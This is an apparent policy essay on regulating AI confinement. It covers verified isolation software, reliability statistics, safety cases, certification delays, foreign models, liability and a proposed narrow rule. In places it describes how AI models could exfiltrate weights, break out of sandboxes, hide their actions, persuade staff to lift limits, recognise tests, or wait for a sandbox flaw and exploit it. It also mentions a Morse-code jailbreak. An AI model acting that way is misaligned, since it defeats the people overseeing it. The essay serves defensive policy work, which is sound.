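The proofs assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, and they are still incomplete. Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that they cover the core operations for starting, running and stopping a virtual machine. They don't yet cover the management of devices attached through PCI, the usual way to connect AI chips to a server. The engine also runs only on servers with one of Amazon's own general-purpose processors. An AI company could use it to isolate the machines where an agent runs code, but it wouldn't yet protect a typical server that holds the model's weights.

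*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists other properties that engineers could try to prove. One is a limit on how much data can leave a network. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and a verified gateway lets out at most a gigabyte a day, copying them through it would take at least 1,000 days. Another is that access rules hold, such as a rule that agent A can contact agent B but not agent C. A third is that the system records every action and nobody can alter the log.

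The paper also proposes a tamper-resistant hardware module that would hold the weights and run the model without releasing the weights. Such modules are probably several years away. A thief could also ask the model many questions and train a copy on its answers, a problem that Gekker and colleagues consider unsolved. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from these recommendations.

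| Danger | What engineers could prove | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model or thief copies the weights over a network | A limit on outgoing data | Copying through the model's answers, or theft by an insider |
| A model breaks out of a test environment | Isolation from other machines | Wrong settings or faulty hardware |
| An agent uses a tool without permission | Access control | Harmful use of permitted tools |
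| An agent hides what it did | A complete log that nobody can alter | Nobody notices the harm in time |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Every answer passes through a filter | The filter misjudges an answer |
| A model persuades staff to remove its limits | A change needs approval from several people | The model persuades them all |

With the right settings, verified isolation would probably have stopped the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but it would do much less to stop a model from causing harm through access its developer intentionally gave it. Companies want agents that can send emails, change software and order supplies. Each of these permissions lets the model affect people and computers that the proof doesn't describe. For example, engineers could prove that an agent sends messages only to approved servers, but one of those servers might have an unknown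 flaw that an ordinary-looking message could trigger.

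## Can a regulator tell whether the risk of catastrophe has fallen?

A regulator can measure whether some causes of catastrophe have become rarer, but it can't measure the risk of catastrophe, because there has never been an AI catastrophe to count. Even a decade without one would prove little, as with airliner software, so the regulator would have to rely on defect counts, tests, proofs and arguments. The arithmetic below applies to all software, whoever wrote it. The AI examples concern models and the code that confines them.

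### Most defects hardly ever cause a failure

Removing 90% of a program's defects can reduce its failures by only about 1%. In a program with 100 defects, for example, ninety might each cause a failure once in 5,000 years of use, and the other ten might each cause one every five years. The program would fail about 2.02 times a year. If engineers removed the ninety defects that rarely cause failures, it would still fail 2.00 times a year.

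Real software can be almost this lopsided. In 1984 E. N. Adams published estimates of how often each defect in some large IBM systems caused a failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints the figures for nine products. The table shows one of these products, with the share of failures calculated from the other two columns.

| Average time for one defect to cause a failure | Share of defects | Share of failures |
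|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Removing the rarest 91% of these defects would prevent only 12% of the failures. Removing the most troublesome 2% would prevent about two thirds.

Testers and users tend to run into the troublesome defects first, so early repairs help the most. Littlewood gives the example of a command and control system that, after 40 failures and repairs, ran for an average of 289 seconds between failures. By the 130th failure the average had risen to 1,054 seconds, but reaching that point took almost 12 times as much testing as reaching the 40th.

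Code review, static analysis and proof can find a defect however rarely it causes trouble, so many of the defects they remove would have made little difference in ordinary use. But one of the 5,000-year defects could be the one that lets a model out of its test environment, and neither a defect count nor a revert rate would distinguish it from the others.

### How long would a test have to run?

If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). That chance falls to 5% when λt is about 3. A tester who has seen no failures in t hours can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 3/t. To show a rate of at most one failure per billion hours, the usual target for an airliner's most critical functions, the tester would have to run the program for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.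 With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take about 34 years.

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail.

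In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that someone who knows only that a program has run for T hours without failing should put the chance of it surviving another t hours at T/(T + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand, and about a 9% chance of another ten thousand.

These calculations assume that the failure rate is constant, that the test inputs resemble those in real use, that the tester recognises every failure, and that nobody changes the program. A repair violates the last assumption, and it might introduce a worse defect than the one it removes. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the testing from zero.

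Testing works for modest targets. A computer system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station shuts down the reactor in an emergency. If such a system responds correctly to 46,000 realistic test emergencies in a row, engineers can be 99% confident that it will fail in at most one in 10,000 emergencies. Engineers ran a test of that size after the station received its licence. Before that, experts had judged that the evidence supported only a failure rate of one in 1,000, which a review of the rest of the plant's safety case showed was good enough.

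The aviation standard DO-178B, which preceded DO-178C, set no failure rate for software because its writers didn't trust any method of estimating one. Littlewood objects that this leaves readers to assume that the recommended procedures achieve one failure per billion hours, with no evidence that they do. Airliners have since built up an excellent record, but a regulator has to decide before an aircraft enters service. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508's writers also accepted that testing can hardly ever demonstrate failure rates as low as the standard's strictest targets.

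### What a proof adds

Around 2000, Littlewood suggested estimating the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never have a failure of the kind that matters, however long it runs. This is a stronger claim than a proof of correctness, because a program can meet a faulty specification. Since a perfect program never fails,

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) presents this formula as a link between proofs and the failure rates that safety engineers need. Suppose assessors believe that a verified program has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect and, after testing it, that an imperfect version would fail on at most one request in 10,000. If the two judgements are independent, the chance of failure on any request is at most one in 10 million. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million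 requests without a failure, while showing a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000.

The benefit is even greater over a long period. If a program has a 99% chance of being perfect, it has at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of requests, whereas the odds based on testing alone fall with each request. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think aircraft certification works this way. Thorough checks and some test flights justify a few months of service with a small fleet, and each period without a failure then justifies a larger fleet. An AI company could release a model in stages for the same reason. But a 1% chance of an eventual failure would be far too high if that failure could kill millions of people.

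Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, apply the idea to a complex system with a simple backup, such as Sizewell B's 100,000 lines of code and the hard-wired system behind them. If the main system fails in one emergency in 1,000 and the backup has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the risk that both fail together is at most one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for mistakes that could defeat both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the plant needs, which brings the total to two in 100,000.

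If engineers made the main system ten times more reliable and the backup a hundred times less likely to be imperfect, the risk from separate faults would fall a thousandfold. The total risk would only halve, because the allowance for shared mistakes would stay the same. Such a mistake affected an Airbus A340 in February 2005, when it lost two of its four engines over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one seemed to be working better. The one in use couldn't send its commands. A separate system monitored the fuel levels, but its low-fuel warning had no effect unless both computers had failed. The crew landed in Amsterdam.

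### Where could the probability of perfection come from?

Littlewood and Rushby think it credible that thoroughly verified software has a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing this probability. One way to estimate it is to ask certifiers how many of 100 programs that passed the same checks would ever fail. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops another, which uses the record of similar systems.

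It takes a very long record of perfect systems to justify a low probability that the next one is imperfect. Under a standard rule that Littlewood and Strigini use for someone who starts with no other knowledge, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding next time. Thirty perfect systems in a row would leave a one in 32 chance that the next is imperfect. Reaching one in 1,000 would take 998 perfect systems. There are fewer known verified systems than that, and they are less than perfect once the parts the proofs don't cover are counted. Engineers can also never be sure that an old system was perfect, only that it hasn't failed yet.

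The details of the proof might be a better source. An assessor could have more confidence in a short specification that several teams have checked, a proof that independent checkers have accepted, and a complete list of what the proof assumes. But Littlewood points out that if the proof turns out to be wrong, an assessor can't use it to estimate how often the program will fail. Rushby also considers wrong requirements the main source of failures in safety-critical systems. Nobody has a full specification of a chatbot's behaviour, so any probability of perfection assigned to it would be little more than a guess.

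### Why AI upsets the sums

An input that comes up once in a trillion ordinary requests can still be dangerous, because an attacker may search for it. Reliability calculations that assume failures happen by chance leave this risk out. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions an AI system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. A test on a million typical requests would probably have contained no Morse code. Proof has an advantage over testing here, because a valid proof covers every permitted input, whoever chooses it.

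A capable model might also search for flaws in the software that confines it. Littlewood and Rushby's formula partly allows for this, since it assumes that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. But it also assumes that a flaw in the backup doesn't make the main system more likely to fail. For an AI model in a sandbox, the model's good behaviour is the main protection and the sandbox is the backup. Suppose the model tries to break out in one task in 1,000, and the sandbox has a one in 100 chance of being flawed. The formula gives a risk of at most one in 100,000 per task. If the model instead behaves well until it notices a flaw and then always uses it, tests in a sound sandbox would show no attempts, but the risk could be as high as one in 100 per task.

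An AI company could gather evidence much faster than an aircraft manufacturer, because a million copies of a model would run for three billion hours in about four months. But at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, those copies would also cause one about every six weeks. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, four months without a catastrophic failure would give only even odds of another four. The test would also mean releasing the model and waiting to see whether a catastrophe happened.

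Three monitors that are copies of the same model will miss the same attacks as one would alone. Even separate teams make overlapping mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of a program, and testers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

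Finally, the conditions of use keep changing. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another. A billion hours of safely editing spreadsheets is little evidence of how an agent will handle a company's email. A developer that retrains its model every few weeks would also never finish a four-month test of any one version.

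### Safety cases

A regulator can't tell from any single number whether the risk has fallen, but it can ask for a safety case, in which the developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a general top-level claim that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will do what it should without introducing unacceptable risks. The scope matters because a claim about one agent doing one job is much easier to support than a claim about a chatbot that anyone can ask anything.

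Suppose an AI company wants to use an agent to write code for its own systems. Its top claim might be that the agent will not cause serious harm outside the company in the next six months. The case could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach only the company's code store | A proof of the isolation software and a connection test before each task | Someone changes the settings after the test |
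| Its code does no serious harm once in use | Automatic checks, and a person's approval of every change | The reviewer misses a hidden flaw |
| The agent rarely tries to get around its limits | Tests of conduct and records of earlier tasks | The agent recognises the tests |
| Staff would stop an attempt within ten minutes | Drills with planted attempts | Real attempts look different |
| The other four claims stay true | An automatic end to permission when the model or its tools change | Somebody makes a change without recording it |

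Some of the claims overlap on purpose, so that one mistake doesn't immediately lead to harm. But if the top claim depends on all five, the doubts add up. An assessor who has 95% confidence in each claim can justify only 75% confidence in all five together, unless the doubts are known to overlap. That is much too low when a failure could be catastrophic, and a real case would have many more claims.

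The company might not have to write every part of its assurance case itself. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests that manufacturers build their cases from their suppliers' cases, so a cloud provider could supply the case for isolation. Somebody would still have to check that the AI company uses the product under the conditions the supplier assumed.

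Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson object that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, and may not look hard for evidence that it isn't. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Kierans and colleagues cite research on a similar habit in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance hid the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

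In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) reply that the arguments should be more rigorous. They want each step to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the evidence and smaller claims are. "Our testers couldn't get out of the sandbox, so the agent can't either" is not deductive, but it could be replaced with "Every connection passes through the gateway, and the gateway blocks every address not on the list, so the agent can reach only listed addresses." The second version makes it obvious that someone has to show that every connection does pass through the gateway.

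This would expose missing steps, but it wouldn't stop a company from accepting weak evidence for a step it wants to believe. Leveson suggests trying to show that the system is unsafe. A regulator could combine the two ideas by paying a separate team with access to the same evidence to write the case against the system.

### What could a regulator measure?

It would take about 300 million years without a catastrophe to show from experience that AI meets Stuart Russell's limit of a one in 100 million chance of catastrophe a year, so any claim that it does would have to rest on expert judgement. British assessors often refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, however good the evidence looks, because they always have some doubt about the requirements. For a safety system that has to act about once a year, even one in 100,000 is a thousand times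 higher than Russell's limit. An AI regulator could set a similar floor on the probabilities it accepts and require a second, different protection whenever a developer needs a lower risk.

Events that happen more often are easier to measure. If inspectors plant 300 escape attempts and the monitor catches all of them, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of attempts of that kind. If they also find that 20 of 1,000 test environments are wrongly connected to the internet before a new rule and only five of 1,000 after it, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A regulator could track how often agents try to get around restrictions, how long staff take to stop them, and how much of the confinement code has a proof that someone has rechecked.

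*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues for measuring reliability wherever possible, because a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. But according to *The Singapore Consensus*, AI measurements generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. A regulator would therefore need to choose a measurement method before the rule took effect and keep using it. Otherwise, a change in the test could be mistaken for a change in safety.

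Even if the number of faulty environments really fell from 20 to five, that wouldn't show that a catastrophe had become four times less likely. The remaining five might be the ones a capable model could exploit, and a model might cause a catastrophe through access its developer meant to give it. The count could also fall because companies had learned to hide their mistakes, so inspectors would have to choose environments at random and test them without warning.

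## Could strict coding rules be enforced, and at what cost?

A regulator could probably enforce strict rules on a small core of code that confines AI models at a few large companies. Enforcing them on all the software around AI looks impractical, because that software changes daily and people outside those companies write much of it. Experience with encryption software and medical devices suggests that the most serious drawback would be delay, which can make systems less secure. The rules considered here cover code that trains, runs or confines a model, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

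### Which code counts?

A defect almost anywhere in an AI company's software can matter. OpenAI's sign error was in training code, and one of the bugs that garbled Claude's answers was in a compiler. A law covering all "safety-relevant" code would therefore cover nearly everything, or leave companies and officials to argue over whether each program counts. It would also apply to code that the company didn't write, such as Linux, which has about 40 million lines.

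*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* assumes that the effort of proving a program correct grows with the square of its length. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its customers' jobs in separate virtual machines, has about 50,000 lines. Linux is 800 times as long, so proving it correct would take 640,000 times the effort. The essay concludes that without a major advance in AI, proof is feasible only for programs well under 500,000 lines. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, but people still have to read the specification, which is usually shorter for a shorter program.

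The best reply is to regulate only a small core. A law could define that core by function, as any program whose failure could let a model reach a file, network or tool that its developer had denied it. A company then couldn't escape the rule by moving a risky job into a different program. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* recommends similar targets for formal proof, including memory isolation and access control, though Galois specialises in formal methods and would gain from the work. This definition leaves out reward code, where two of the clearest defects occurred, but simple tests would probably have caught both.

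### Two years to approve a product that changes monthly

The United States already has a strict rule for one kind of code. Federal agencies must protect their data with validated cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that does the encryption. An accredited laboratory tests each module, then reviewers from a joint American and Canadian programme check the laboratory's report. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing and validation have taken up to two years, while software modules change every few weeks or months.

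A patch can invalidate the approval. According to NIST, users need frequent updates to stay ahead of attackers but can't install them quickly without losing the module's validation. Users who stay compliant may therefore have to run software with a known vulnerability.

When a provider can't find a cryptographic module that is both validated and free of known vulnerabilities, the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services, FedRAMP (2025), generally prefers an unvalidated module with no known vulnerabilities to a validated one that has them. The policy makes an exception where other protections already block the known vulnerability. Providers that use updated versions of a validated module must show that each major version is submitted for validation within six months of its release. FedRAMP's *Using Cryptographic Modules* describes a newer approval route that no longer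 explicitly requires validated modules in some cases.

The validators have also tried to speed up. Lawlor (2025), who works at a testing laboratory, estimated in an October talk that the programme had about 15 staff. It had 236 modules in process and had issued seven validations in August and September combined. At that pace, clearing the queue would have taken more than five years. The programme planned to review some simpler modules less fully and clear the queue by mid-2026. In *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, Archer (2026) wrote in May that the programme had been working on the backlog over the past year, so two years may no longer be the normal wait. But in late November 2026, NIST was still telling applicants in its *Modules In Process List* that reports go to reviewers "as resources become available".

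AI makes this kind of delay more dangerous. According to Galois, Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models to look for the same bugs. If each repair to an AI company's gateway needed a new government review, attackers would have months to exploit a flaw the company already knew how to fix.

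### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have found two ways around this problem. One is to let security fixes through. The FDA doesn't usually need to review a change made solely to strengthen a device's security, but the manufacturer is responsible for validating it, because a bad patch could stop a machine that a patient depends on. ECRI's *Software Patches for Medical Devices* (2020) advises hospitals not to patch devices without the manufacturer's guidance. Even when patches are allowed, they may not be installed. *Patching Up*, by Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues, notes that connected medical devices reportedly often run outdated software.

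A pre-approved change plan lets a manufacturer retrain an AI device within agreed limits. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan assess the changes' possible effects. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung disease, retrained it under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on patients whose data hadn't been used in training, and do no worse than the original for particular groups of patients.

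Few manufacturers have used the option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports change plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, perhaps because the guidance was new. The median review took 162 days, long enough for an AI company that retrained its model every three weeks to produce seven more versions.

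Change plans would suit confinement code better than they suit diagnostic tools. The plan could allow a new version of a gateway to go live once a proof checker has accepted a proof that it meets the same specification as the old one. No official would have to judge whether the new version was good enough, because the proof would show that it met the approved specification. An urgent patch could go live before its proof was finished, with a deadline for completing it.

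### Reviewers and inspectors

A rule that a person must approve every change would be expensive when AI writes most of them. At the output He and colleagues measured, 800 developers would produce about 35,000 changes a month. If each review took 20 minutes, the company would need about 74 full-time reviewers, and many would probably start approving changes they hadn't understood. If only 1% of the changes touched the confinement core, having two people each spend an hour on every one of those would take fewer than five full-time staff.

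Government inspectors would be harder to find. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that much of what they would need to know is secret or exists only in employees' heads, and that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to attract people who could interpret it. He proposes that AI companies fund a supervised body like FINRA, whose $1.3 billion budget comes from brokers' fees and nearly matches that of the federal agency that oversees it. The new body could pay market wages and borrow safety staff from the companies.

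Those staff might go easy on their employers. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, while an AI body might have a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas acknowledges this risk and proposes independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a government agency willing to overrule the body. He also argues that outsiders could watch a dozen companies much more closely than thousands of brokers.

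Automatic proof checking would reduce the number of experts needed, since nobody has to read a proof that a trusted checker has accepted. Inspectors would focus on the specification, the list of assumptions and the settings, and confirm that the program in use is the one the proof covers. They could do this on the company's premises without taking away its code. Some human judgement would still be needed. Even the automated validation programme that Celi and colleagues describe will need a person to notice if, for example, someone has submitted a network switch as a software module. An inspector at an AI company would similarly need to notice if a valid proof covered a gateway that half the traffic bypasses.

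### When passing the check becomes the goal

Companies can satisfy a rule without achieving its purpose. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* compares the number of AI devices that American regulators had cleared for sale by December 2025 with the number tested for their effect on patients' health. The other devices may work well, but clearance alone doesn't show that they make patients healthier.

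A strict standard can also encourage people to avoid the thing it regulates. FedRAMP worried that its encryption rules might lead cloud providers to leave data unencrypted where they could. Similarly, an AI company could avoid a rule about confinement software by running its agents without separate confinement, so the law would have to require confinement as well as regulate its quality.

Random checks of the running system would help with both problems. Inspectors could take control of the environment where the model normally runs and try to reach a forbidden address from it. A company with a wrong setting would fail this check even if its paperwork was complete.

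### Models from other countries

American rules on training code can't bind a developer in China, and Chinese models are already common in the United States. In a joint report published in November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees compare these models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). American phone networks bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap and good enough, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment. The chairs argue that models will be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

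Some of the evidence comes from companies that the committees questioned. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States.

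*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list what a product contains. A bipartisan bill from June 2025, described by MeriTalk, would stop most federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models. Purchasing rules like these could change what the government and its contractors use, but they wouldn't cover a food delivery company that downloads a model for free.

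Disclosure rules would reach further. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials had discussed making companies name on their websites the Chinese models they use. Companies could comply only if they knew which models their suppliers had used. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

Export conditions might work on foreign companies that need American chips. The United States could restrict chip sales to buyers that agree to confine their models to a verified standard, but it would need inspectors abroad and couldn't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

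An advantage of a confinement rule is that it can apply to anyone who runs a model in the country, wherever the model was trained. The proof treats the model as an unknown program, so a Chinese model needs no separate proof. But no such rule would stop criminals. The House report says that the latest model from the Chinese company Zhipu is unusually good at hacking, and that its safeguards can be removed with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also describes break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a model from DeepSeek.

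Strict rules could even increase the use of foreign models. The committees found that price was one of the main reasons companies chose them, so anything that made American models much more expensive would lead more companies to use foreign ones.

### Would small firms pay the most?

Certification costs much the same whether a company is large or small. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the full cost of validating a cryptographic module at $200,000 or more, and the time required at 18 to 30 months. For a start-up earning $2 million a year, $200,000 is 10% of revenue, but it is 0.02% of a billion-dollar research budget. The wait could hurt a small company more than the cost, since it may run out of money before it can sell anything.

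Thomas doesn't think compliance costs would do much to protect the leading AI companies from competition, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train. He is probably right about rivals at the frontier. Compliance costs are a greater danger to the many small companies that build products on other people's models, so a rule should either exempt them or let them rent a confinement system that someone else has already proved secure. Renting would be cheap, but it would also give the big cloud companies another advantage.

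### Making developers pay for catastrophes

Strict liability would leave companies free to choose their own methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill covering capable general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to pay if such a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, or prove a defect as the EU's Product Liability Directive requires. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions.

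Unlike any coding rule, the bill covers learned behaviour as well as code. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. Removing the risk for $2 billion a year would be well worth it for society but a bad deal for the company. Thomas makes the same objection, and adds that a court can't reverse a catastrophe.

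The bill also exempts companies that merely use a model. If a Chinese model caused a disaster while an American company was running it, the victims would have to rely on other laws or try to collect from a developer in China.

Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts can already use voluntary standards to decide whether a company was careless. In 1932, a court held that a tugboat owner breached his duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a court might find an AI company careless for skipping a connection test that takes a few seconds. Records of such tests would help both careful companies and the victims of careless ones in court.

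They also suggest federal certification modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. AI companies might accept strict checks in exchange for a similar cap, but the public would then bear more of the cost of a disaster.

### Insurance and public money

Insurers could require safety measures before they cover a company. According to Thomas, cybersecurity insurers have recently reduced their customers' risks, mostly by getting them to adopt familiar precautions such as prompt patching. An AI insurer could likewise require connection tests. But private insurers would struggle to cover a catastrophe. Thomas notes that the American pool of nuclear insurers offers policies of $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner.

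Public funding addresses a different problem, which is that everyone who uses an open-source program benefits from verifying it, but its maintainers bear most of the cost. Governments could pay for verified versions of widely used programs such as KVM, the part of Linux that many cloud companies use to separate virtual machines. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that people may not use these versions. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but few people adopted it, partly because existing applications would have needed rewriting. Governments should therefore also pay to make verified programs easy to install.

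| Approach | Does it act before any harm? | Does it cover trained behaviour? | Does it reach free foreign models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for confinement code | Yes | It limits what the model can reach | Yes, where law-abiding companies run them |
| Strict liability | Only as a threat | Yes | In theory, but victims may be unable to collect |
| Insurance | Through the conditions of a policy | If the insurer tests for it | Only if the user buys insurance |
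| Purchasing rules | Yes | If the contract requires tests | Only in government work |
| Public funding | Yes | No | If the people who run them adopt the software |

### A narrow rule

The narrowest rule that answers most of these objections would cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that run one of the most capable models as an agent, including during internal tests. The regulator would keep a list of those models, wherever their developers were based. The rule could have five parts:

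1. The company must confine the agent with software that has a machine-checked proof that the agent can reach only what the settings allow.
2. Before each task, an automatic test must try to reach something forbidden and fail.
3. The regulator approves the specification once. New versions can go live as soon as two independent checkers accept their proofs, and urgent security fixes can go live up to 30 days earlier.
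4. Inspectors test running systems at random, recheck the proofs and publish what they assume.
5. A company can comply by renting confinement that another company has proved, and public money pays for at least one free version.

The first part would need to be phased in because Amazon's verified isolation doesn't yet cover the usual connection to AI chips. The rule could begin with the machines on which agents run code and later extend to the servers that hold the weights. A renamed copy of a listed model might go undetected until an inspector tested it.

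The Future of Life Institute would probably find this far too weak, because its own standards would require proof that the most powerful systems are controllable. Some AI companies would object to any rule that prescribes a method, as Hall did, and would prefer tests of the finished model. A company like Airbnb might ask why it needs verified confinement for an agent that answers questions about holiday bookings, and the regulator would need to exempt agents that can't run code or reach outside systems. Thomas would probably want an industry body to write the specification, because officials would take too long to update it. The rule would do almost nothing for people who mainly fear that a chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon, because the model could give that help in an ordinary answer, through a connection its developer had approved.
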